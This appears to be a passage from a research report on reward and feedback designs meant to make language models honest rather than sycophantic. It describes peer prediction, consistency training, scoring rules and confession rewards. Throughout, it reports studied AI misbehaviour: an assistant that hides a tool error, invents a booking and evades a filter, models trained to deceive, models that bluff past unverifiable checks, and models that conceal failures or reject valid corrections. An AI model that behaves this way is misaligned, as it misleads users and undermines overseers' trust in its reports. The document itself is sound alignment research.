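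Asking for ratings later doesn't help unless people learn something in the meantime. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better. If a company only delayed its ratings, they might change mostly because people are inconsistent.

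### Asking someone who knows more

Third-party raters have no personal stake in hearing that they were right, but they may know no more than the user. Wen and colleagues paid judges to spot wrong answers, yet in the reading task the judges still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

Information seems to matter more than independence. When Chandna and colleagues reran that task, training made the model more accurate when it and its reward model had the whole passage, but not when they had only part of it. This experiment used a reward model, but human raters who can't see the evidence have the same problem.

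When an assistant carries out tasks, raters also need to see what it did. A rater who saw the booking tool's error message could tell a real booking from an invented one. That may not be enough, since Williams and colleagues' automated filter was given the error and still often failed to detect that the assistant was hiding it.

Service companies get informed ratings from mystery shoppers, trained inspectors who pose as customers and score specific parts of the service. *Mystery Shopping as a Strategic Management Practice in Multi-Site Firms* (Block, Friebel and colleagues, 2022) studied three European retail chains that hired agencies to inspect each shop about once a month, for about €25 to €50 a visit.

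In two of the chains, a shop's inspection score determined whether it was likely to get a bonus, and its sales determined the size. The third, a franchise network, fined shops that scored too low. Scores had little relation to sales, so a manager who looked only at sales would have learned little about service. A developer could use informed ratings in the same way, rewarding approval only when an answer has passed an accuracy check.

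Some evidence suggests that mystery shopping changes what professionals do. Block and colleagues cite research linking it to doctors in China overprescribing less and police in India registering crimes more often. The research on doctors is especially relevant because an inspector posing as a patient can know beforehand that no drug is needed, whereas real patients usually can't.

Latham, Ford and Tzabbar studied a restaurant whose managers used mystery shoppers' reports to coach staff (*Enhancing employee and organizational performance through coaching based on mystery shopper feedback*, 2012). Performance rose, then fell when the managers scaled back the coaching and later stopped it. The same thing happened in two more restaurants. The study did not use random assignment, but the repeated rise and fall makes coincidence less likely.

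Call monitoring has a more direct link to dishonesty. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a field experiment with 768 telemarketers who asked for donations. According to Innovation Growth Lab, some of them cheated or shirked much more when their employer monitored them less. Many others did not, so monitoring wasn't the only thing keeping employees honest. Those who did cheat or shirk more tended to think their employer was unfair or uncaring.

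The Canadian auditors tested the tax agency by phoning it with questions they could already answer. A developer could similarly have testers pose as users with false beliefs and use the testers' grades in training. This would work only for questions the testers can answer, and only if they resemble the users most at risk. The model that encouraged only gullible users would have given good advice to a sceptical tester.

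Checkers can also miss mistakes, as the tax agency's own evaluators did.

### Asking a different question

One of the easiest changes would be to ask whether an answer was correct instead of whether the user liked it. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter version. Its raters, who had at least a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical field, saw the correct answer beside two anonymous replies and were told to put correctness first. They could consider politeness, fluency and length only to break a tie, and could also call the replies equal or say both were bad.

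These instructions would stop a rater from choosing a false answer for its warmth. But the raters also had the correct answer, so the protocol provides little evidence of what users would do if a company only reworded its question.

The best available evidence on wording comes from comparing preference datasets. Raters in the Community Alignment project showed almost no overall preference for agreement, unlike voters on Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that measured preferences depend partly on who the raters are and what kind of judgement they are asked to make. But the two projects differed in too many other ways to show how much the instructions mattered.

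Asking raters about correctness instead of overall quality might make little difference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) cites earlier research in which people's judgements of whether an answer was correct almost perfectly matched their judgements of its overall quality. They may already have cared most about correctness, or they may have assumed that an answer they liked was correct. If they assumed this, asking about correctness would just collect the same opinion again. This second explanation is plausible because, as the paper notes, raters can find errors hard to detect.

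Users could be asked whether an answer changed their mind. Rewarding a yes would not favor answers that repeat what the user already thought, but it could favor persuasive falsehoods. A yes would therefore be more useful for choosing which conversations to check than as a reward.

A direct test would randomly assign raters to three groups and show them all the same pairs of answers, one true and one false. The first group would say which answer they liked, the second which was correct, and the third which had changed their mind. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

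### Requiring approval from people who disagree

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The system, Community Notes, does not simply show the notes with the most votes. It looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree with one another. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the core formula, which in words is

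predicted rating = general mood + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all these numbers from past ratings. If people on one side like a note and people on the other don't, the viewpoint term can explain their ratings. A note gets a high helpfulness score only for approval that viewpoint doesn't explain. The core model labels a note helpful if its score is 0.40 or above and not helpful if its score is −0.08 or below.

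Suppose 80 of 100 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, the general mood is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous. With these invented figures, and ignoring a correction that pulls the estimates towards zero, two notes would score as follows:

| | Approval from the 80 | Approval from the 20 | Overall approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
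|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 95% | 5% | 77% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Bridging note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |

The partisan note would win a simple vote, but only the bridging note reaches 0.40. The larger group can't get a note approved by outnumbering the smaller one.

The notes that pass the cross-viewpoint rule seem accurate, at least on one topic. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. That figure doesn't show what the rule contributes, since notes chosen by simple vote might have been accurate too.

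The rule also leaves out many notes. Raters on both sides may never agree that a true note about a divisive subject is helpful. Among notes by human writers that had at least ten ratings or had already received a verdict, only 10.4% were rated helpful. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly declining since May 2024.

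Some AI systems already learn from this kind of approval. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed training a reward model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a note, then rewarding a language model for the part of the predicted approval that raters' viewpoints don't explain. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, have since built a note writer that uses a Grok model trained on what contributors previously found helpful. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful.

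This shows that a model can learn to win approval across viewpoints. But Miller and colleagues judge the model by the same kind of ratings it learned from, and don't report how many of its notes are accurate. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o also did well on the kind of feedback used to train it.

For an AI assistant, the method would need several people to rate each answer, which normally only the user sees. It could be especially useful against a model that agrees with whoever is asking. If a user describes an argument with a friend, an answer that both of them consider fair is probably less one-sided than one that pleases only the user.

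People who disagree about politics can still share a false belief, such as that antibiotics cure colds. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's official implementation represents each viewpoint with a single number, to avoid reading too much into limited data. It could therefore treat agreement among people who differ on that one scale as agreement among people who differ in every relevant way.

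### Scoring people against one another

Peer prediction rewards people for honest answers without checking whether the answers are true. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, it asks people what they believe and how they think others will answer. Part of each person's score is

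information score = ln(share who gave this answer / average predicted share)

An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than the geometric mean of people's predictions. A second part of the score penalises inaccurate predictions.

For example, suppose 60% of a large group say antibiotics cure colds, and 40% say they don't. The believers predict that 80% of people will agree with them. The others know the belief is widespread and predict that 65% will hold it.

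| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics cure colds | 60% | 74% | −0.20 |
| Antibiotics do not cure colds | 40% | 25% | +0.47 |

The correct answer wins despite being less popular. The inaccurate predictions also cost the believers another 0.10 points each, but the others only 0.01.

The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own belief as evidence of what others believe. Those who doubt the antibiotics expect 35% of people to say no, while believers expect only 20%. A doubter can therefore expect "no" to be more common than the average prediction, and so has a reason to say it. This reasoning depends on people starting with similar assumptions, others answering honestly and the group being large.

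The serum rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If nearly everyone in the example sincerely believed the antibiotics worked, they would honestly give the wrong answer.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) replaced the crowd with 64 answers from one model to the same true-or-false question. Each prompt included a user's opinion, and each answer included a prediction of how many people would say "true". They used the truth serum score as the training reward, so they needed neither human ratings nor an answer key.

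Training reduced how often a small SmolLM3 model changed its answer when the user stated an opinion, from 23% to 4%. Its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method worked less well on four other small models. Only one of them became significantly less sycophantic on the same test, and only with one of the two prompts. The researchers had to pick an earlier version of that model by hand, because further training made it give the same answer with and without the user's opinion. In longer conversations with repeated objections, all five models held their positions longer on average, three of them significantly.

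The theory also doesn't fully explain the results. Rewarding only the predictions worked almost as well as using the full score, even though that part of the score doesn't depend on the model's answer. A variant with stronger guarantees of honesty for small groups did not reduce sycophancy. When the researchers had correct answers to train on, a simpler method cut changed answers to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation.

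Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a different score. A small model predicts one model's answer before and after reading another's:

score = ln(probability after reading / probability before reading)

An answer earns 0.69 if reading it raises the small model's probability for the other answer from 20% to 40%, and loses 0.69 if reading it lowers that probability to 10%. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps predict what others will say, including their mistakes.

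Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive. Training it on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers then restored most of the accuracy it had lost. The model that made the predictions had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better than direct judgements by a 7-billion-parameter model. But only one of the four models that supplied the answers had instructions to deceive. The researchers prove that a model doesn't benefit from deceiving alone, but leave open what happens when models deceive together.

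If approval training taught every model in the group the same falsehood, their answers might predict one another well. Models can also share honest mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found four genuine cases, among 198 science questions, in which every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer. Each error came from a shared convention or rule of thumb, so comparing the models' answers could not have revealed it.

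### Treating a thumbs-down as a fault report

Developers can also collect feedback as they do now but treat a thumbs-down as a reason to have a reviewer check the answer. If the answer was wrong, the reviewer's correction could become a training example or a test question. If it was right, the thumbs-down would not count against it.

In the earlier example, the only users who clicked thumbs-down were those the assistant had corrected about antibiotics. Reviewers would find its answers accurate and not change the model. They would still need spot checks to find false answers that nobody complained about.

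*Mystery shopping programmes and human resource management* also recommends using inspectors' reports to diagnose problems with a service. The restaurant study suggests this can work when managers act on the reports, but the Canadian tax agency made little use of its call reviews.

Reviewing every complaint would be expensive, so a developer might first filter out unclear ones. The system in *Learning through Discernment* uses a small model to check whether the user has clearly judged the result. It ignores sarcasm, silence and thanks for the assistant's effort, then scores the remaining verdicts. This would discard many hearts that users send only to say goodbye. But it would keep clear verdicts that are mistaken, such as "you were right, the antibiotics worked" from a user who would have recovered without them.

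*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) goes further by training the model directly on users' complaints. The model recalculates how likely each word of its answer is given the user's next message, and training discourages words that become less likely. If the user writes "I said YES or NO only", this penalises the unwanted explanation. If the user wrongly insists that antibiotics cure colds, it could penalise the model's accurate correction, because trained models often give in to objections. A reviewer who checked the facts would prevent this.

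Findings differ on how much user complaints help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that they reveal faults models can't find on their own. Liu and colleagues found that most negative feedback followed unsatisfying answers, which supports using it to find faults. But when they had a strong model rewrite a weaker model's answer using the feedback, the result wasn't necessarily better than a new answer the strong model wrote without it.

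Many users also struggle to explain what went wrong, as several participants said in interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026). Some said they rarely or never gave an AI feedback.

### Which designs have the best evidence

This ranking gives most weight to experiments that changed the feedback and then measured accuracy or a closely related outcome:

| Design | Best evidence | If nobody can check the answer soon |
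|---|---|---|
| 1. Hindsight feedback | Controlled training, followed by a test in which people made better purchases | Works only if a simulator can predict the outcome |
| 2. Informed third parties | Better accuracy when the reward model saw the evidence, plus studies of service workers | Can judge the evidence, but not confirm the outcome |
| 3. Peer prediction | Controlled training, with uneven results across small models | Can work, but misses shared errors |
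| 4. Cross-viewpoint approval | Accurate notes on one topic, without a comparison rule | Can work, but misses shared errors |
| 5. Fault reports | Mixed results from learning from complaints | Misses errors that users can't notice |
| 6. Different question | Differences between datasets | Unknown |

Informed raters could reasonably rank first for questions with known answers, since they can check claims that hindsight would never expose. They rank second here because the experiment with fuller information used a reward model and also changed other things, while the studies of service workers are about people.

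No design can reliably reward the truth when nobody knows it. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement taken at 40 will prevent dementia at 80. The user can't judge the answer for decades, and any simulated outcome would be a guess. Peer prediction and cross-viewpoint approval could both produce a score today, but they could still reward a false answer if the ratings, from people or models, reflected a shared, unfounded optimism about the supplement.

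Experts could at least judge whether the answer's confidence matches the evidence. If no trial has followed people for long enough, the experts should prefer "nobody knows yet" to a confident yes, even if the supplement later turns out to work. Choosing experts who usually disagree about supplements would make the reward less likely to reflect one group's enthusiasm.

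## Can the training reward be built so that honesty pays?

Well-informed raters are expensive, and a company with millions of clicks from users will want to use those clicks anyway. It can change how training uses this feedback, or add a reward that doesn't come from users. These methods don't need users to judge answers any better, but most of them need some other way to tell true from false, such as an answer key or an automated detector. Training will then favour any false answer that gets past that check.

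### A penalty for endorsing false claims

The proof by Shapira and colleagues that approval training can amplify sycophancy also suggests how to cancel the effect. They add one condition to training: the model must not endorse users' false claims more often than it did before. Of all the models that meet this condition, they look for the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They prove that a developer can get it by training in the ordinary way on a corrected reward:

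corrected reward = reward − λ × A

As before, A is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it. The penalty λ is

λ = (1/β) × ln(average e^(β × reward) of endorsements / average e^(β × reward) of corrections)

or zero if that comes out negative. Both averages are over the starting model's own answers, and a larger β means more optimization pressure.

In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, endorsements earned 1.0 and corrections 0.6, so the penalty λ is 0.4. With that penalty, the endorsement rate stays at 30% however hard the developer trains, instead of reaching 76% at β = 5. When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on the training pressure β. In the example where endorsements always earned 1 and one correction in ten earned 2, λ is about 0.51 at β = 1. At β = 3 it is zero, because training already favors the corrections that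 earn 2.

The penalty leaves the rest of the reward intact, so training still favours a clear correction over a muddled one. But it only stops the model from endorsing the claim more often than it did at the start, so a model that started at 30% will stay at 30%. To lower the rate to 5% at β = 5, the developer would need a penalty of about 0.82.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. This keeps the average rate from rising, though the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They did not test either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar agreement score from a reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

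The hard part is building the detector, which has to judge whether the user's claim is false and whether the answer endorses it. The detector will make mistakes, and when it marks a true claim as false, the penalty discourages warranted agreement. Suppose a user correctly says that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, the model would agree 90% of the time without the penalty, and the reward favours neither answer. If the detector marks the claim as false, a penalty of 0.4 at β = 5 cuts agreement to 55%.

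Judging the answer can be just as hard. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used language models to judge whether AI tutors had given in to students' misconceptions. The judges disagreed in 14.1% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 9.3% for Claude 4.5, mostly where a reply mixed a correction with empathy, hedging and partial concession. A model trained against such judges could learn to endorse claims in this style, much as the booking model learned to hide errors in ways its filter missed.

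### Giving the same answer whatever the user thinks

A developer can also train a model not to change its answer when the user states an opinion, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

In the simpler method, researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. They then added a sentence in which the user said they preferred a particular wrong option, and fine-tuned the model to give its original answer to this version too. The other method trains the model's internal activity instead of its words, so that its activity while reading the question with the user's opinion matches its activity while reading the question alone.

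The table shows how often each model resisted a user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on the same test without suggestions.

| Model | Resisted, before | Resisted, trained on answers | Resisted, trained on activity | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, trained on answers | Accuracy, trained on activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
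| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The smaller models improved by roughly 10 to 15 points, usually without losing accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable of the five, had less to gain and became slightly less accurate. It matters that the target answers come from the model itself. Training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its accuracy to 66.4%.

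Consistency training teaches a model to give everyone the answer it gives when the user hasn't stated an opinion. If that answer is that antibiotics cure colds, the model learns to say so even to users who know better. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* also cites evidence from Africa and Mani (2026) that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models that researchers have deliberately made sycophantic. Making a model sycophantic is easy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user always supplied the correct answer and the model confirmed it, and the models learned to confirm users' wrong answers too.

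Irpan and colleagues' training had the opposite imbalance. The user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model could learn that users' suggestions are worthless. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes this problem, in which the model follows hints less without learning which ones deserve attention.

### When a model stops accepting corrections

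Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this side effect in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model had answered correctly, the user named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When a model had answered wrongly, it received a note containing evidence for the right answer. An ideal model would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

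The researchers then trained each model to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 gave in 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes 53.7 points less often when shown the evidence. On questions about little-known people and things, the same training made it give in less often and correct its mistakes more often. Qwen3 gave in least often before the training, which made it give in more often on all four sets of questions.

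The obvious remedy, training on both kinds of example at once, failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which would help explain why it is hard to train a model to change one without changing the other.

A more capable model can also resist corrections, as Claude Opus 5 did in the comparison described earlier. That comparison doesn't show whether training against sycophancy caused the resistance.

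Part of the trade-off may come from limiting how long the model can reason. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a length limit cuts off a model's reasoning, anything that suppresses sycophancy also suppresses self-correction. With enough room to reason, suppressing one no longer suppresses the other, and being challenged leads models to fix mistakes more often than to abandon correct answers.

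### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the result by running code against tests, checking each step of a formal proof or comparing a number with the known answer. Users' approval then doesn't affect the reward, but the reward covers only what the program checks.

Training rewards often don't check whether a model admits failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on puzzles that require combining four numbers to reach a target. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle. The model admitted 67.7% of its failures before this training and an average of 62.8% afterwards. Individual runs ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, even though all of them solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, produced admission rates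 from 18.6% to 84.8%.

So the reward left it to chance whether the model would hide its failures. Feng and colleagues got more consistent results by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on puzzles it failed, though small models then solved fewer puzzles.

A more systematic problem arises when an automated check can verify one answer but not its opposite. A test can show that a program has a bug, but passing the test doesn't prove that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, had models judge whether programs were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input meant to make the program fail, which earned a reward r if the program did fail. Or it could answer "correct", which always earned b because that answer couldn't be checked.

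Suppose the program is buggy and the model can find a working example of the bug with probability p. Reporting the bug earns p × r on average, and bluffing earns b every time. Honesty should therefore survive if

p × r / b > 1

One of the coding models found a working example 73.5% of the time. If a working example and a bluff each earn a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns only 0.735 on average, so bluffing is the better strategy. For honesty to earn more than a bluff, the reward r for a working example must be above about 1.36.

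Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. In runs below the threshold, the model usually ended up bluffing nearly always, unless training improved its honest attempts quickly enough. No run above the threshold ended this way. In one version of the logic puzzles, a probe could still recover the right answer from the model's internal activity after the model had stopped giving it, so the model was not simply confused.

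Raising r much further caused a different error, teaching the two coding models to see bugs in correct programs. When an honest attempt earned three times as much reward as a bluff on average, the models recognised correct programs as correct only 45% and 52% of the time.

### Checking answers against sources

For factual questions, a program can compare an answer with documents. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the system retrieves documents relevant to the answer and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is consistent with them and 0 if it contains an error. An answer of "I don't know" contains no error, so the model could earn the full reward by always saying it. The training prevents this by penalizing the model for drifting away from the starting model, which already answers many questions correctly.

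When a task calls for a longer answer, a model has more ways to earn the reward without becoming more reliable. It can say less, or say things that are true but irrelevant. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore rewards detail and relevance as well as accuracy. If the penalty depends on the share of false claims, a model can also reduce it by adding obvious truths. Adding ten to an answer with two false claims out of ten lowers the false share from 20% to 10%. To counter this, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives redundant claims less weight and adjusts the penalty according to how well the answer does its medical task.

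Checking claims one at a time also misses misleading omissions. An assistant that praises an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks would pass. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a reward that combines checking against sources with a list of key points each answer should cover. This could catch the omission, but only if the person or model writing the list includes the fund's risks.

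None of this helps much when the documents are wrong or don't exist. No reference work records who was right in a user's argument with a friend, and that is the kind of question where people's ratings favour agreement most.

### Making honest confidence the best strategy

Even with a reliable answer key, rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. A developer can instead have the model state its confidence and score that too. A scoring rule is called proper if the best expected score comes from stating the confidence one really has. The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, is the simplest example. Written so that higher is better, it is

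score = 1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model believes a claim at 60%:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 95% | 0.998 | 0.098 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

A model that misstates its confidence lowers its expected reward by the square of the misstatement. If it says 95% when its confidence is 60%, it loses 0.35², or about 0.12, on average. If the rule subtracted the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) without squaring it, the model's expected reward would be 0.52 for saying 60% and 0.60 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would raise its expected reward.

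Used alone, this score has an obvious loophole. A model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for being right:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

A model that has probability p of being right and states p as its confidence now earns p² on average. At 60% that is 0.36, while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0. Endorsing a user's claim with 95% confidence while giving it only a 10% chance of being true would earn about −0.71 on average.

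The logarithmic rule is proper but fails in this combination because its penalty for confident errors has no limit. Even an honestly reported confidence of 60% would earn about −0.07 on average, so the model would do better to give an answer it knew was wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

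| | Starting model | Rewarded for correctness only | Rewarded for correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, trained task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On the trained task, the model became almost perfectly calibrated and lost little accuracy. On other tasks, its confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

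These questions contained no user opinions, so the results don't show whether the model would stay calibrated when a user disagreed with it. A developer could add opinions, some right and some wrong. The same reward would then favour a model that gave each opinion the weight it deserved, which training against sycophancy often fails to teach.

### Credit for "I don't know"

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who compete on these tests have a reason to train models that guess.

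"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold, t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 90%, the penalty is 9 points. If the model is 60% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3, so it should decline. If it is 95% sure, the expected score is 0.5, so it should answer.

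Kalai and colleagues want this scoring used in established tests. They argue that adding another test for invented facts would achieve little while the tests that determine a model's reputation still reward guessing. Their argument is mathematical, and they do not report training a model this way.

The reward for declining to answer also has to be the right size. Bottman and Oblomkov's threshold applies here too, with "I don't know" as the answer that is always rewarded. One of their models got 70% of its mathematics problems right when it answered. If the reward for "I don't know" had been more than 70% of the reward for a correct answer, training would have pushed the model to stop answering.

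*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (Parris, 2026) suggests a separate reward channel for admissions of uncertainty, so that a gain in friendliness could never offset a loss in that channel. The proposal is untested and doesn't specify how training should choose between a more candid answer and a more useful one.

### A separate reward for owning up

A model that has falsely told a user it made a booking could still tell the developer the truth. In 2025, OpenAI published a method for training models to do this. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it, the model first answers the user and then writes a "confession". The reward for the confession depends on its honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task.

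If the model invents a booking and admits this in its confession, it keeps whatever reward the invention earned and gets another for the admission. The method therefore gives the model a reason to confess but doesn't discourage the lie, and the traveller will still go to the airport unless the company shows them the confession or acts on it. If the company started using confessions to penalise answers, the model would have a reason to stop confessing.

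Someone or something must also be able to judge whether a confession is honest. In the booking example, the error message shows whether it is. It is much harder to tell whether a model knew it was flattering someone's business plan.

*Split Personality Training* proposes a variation in which the honest reporter is a small set of extra parameters. The developer switches these off while the model answers the user, so training the reporter can't affect the answers. The paper also cites a method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Afterward, the models were more willing to admit to hidden goals too.

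Simply asking a model for a report may not be enough. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model with no special training had to fill in a record of its work in the same reply as its answer. The record mirrored the answer, so it would be little help in exposing anything concealed there. But the paper cites Guo and colleagues (2026), who found that specific instructions to report problems make models less deceptive when tools fail.

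### Limiting the weight on approval

A company could also keep approval in the reward but limit its share. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends reducing the weight on user satisfaction when it conflicts with a needed correction. This again requires a way to detect the conflict, so a fixed cap is simpler.

How well a cap works depends on the other rewards. Suppose approval makes up a share w of the total reward and accuracy makes up the rest. The approval reward is 0.4 higher for endorsing a false claim than for correcting it, and the accuracy reward is 0.2 higher for correcting it. With these invented figures, the two effects cancel out when w is one third, and training favours the correction when w is smaller.

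If the accuracy reward scores the two answers the same, perhaps because no source covers the question, approval decides which one training favors, however small its share of the reward. Capping that share then only slows the drift, unless some other reward applies. With a share of one tenth, the gap in reward between the answers is 0.04. In the example about muscle and fat, the endorsement rate would rise from 30% to only 34% at β = 5, but at β = 50 it would reach 76%, the same as at β = 5 with no cap.

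Meta's experiment with hearts comes closest to testing this. Even the lower weight on approval taught the model to say needless goodbyes, probably because nothing else in the reward discouraged them.

A company could also take approval out of training and use it only for monitoring. If approval jumped but accuracy didn't improve, the company would have reason to look for flattery. But this fails if the company then chooses the version with the highest approval, as OpenAI did with HH, because that choice would bring back the same pressure.

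### Tests that can block a release

OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update to let sycophancy tests block a launch. Such a test could catch flattery whether it came from users' clicks, fine-tuning or a grading rubric. But the company has to choose a good test, and existing ones often disagree. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found essentially no agreement (−0.01) between rankings of models under different kinds of pressure. It also cites a comparison in which models that did well on a standard test tended to do worse in replays of realistic use, though chance could explain that result. A company with several tests to choose from could probably find one that its model passes.

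A test that presents only one side of an issue can also mistake an opinion for sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) has users argue each side in turn. The model it examined agreed at least 95% of the time both with users who preferred tea and with users who preferred coffee. On remote work, it agreed every time with one side and 10% of the time with the other, so it was mostly expressing its own opinion. On sugar, a factual topic, it agreed with 90% of users on one side and 74% on the other, so it must have agreed with some users who were wrong.

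A release test that counts only how often a model gives in will favour stubborn models. *Room to Reconsider* recommends also reporting how often the model corrects itself, and letting it finish its reply. A company following this advice would set two limits, and a model would fail if it endorsed too many false claims or rejected too many valid corrections.

The company would also have to repeat the tests on every version it trains. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, two models trained with the same procedure could solve about the same number of puzzles but differ by more than 60 points in how often they admitted failure. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the company has not changed the reward.
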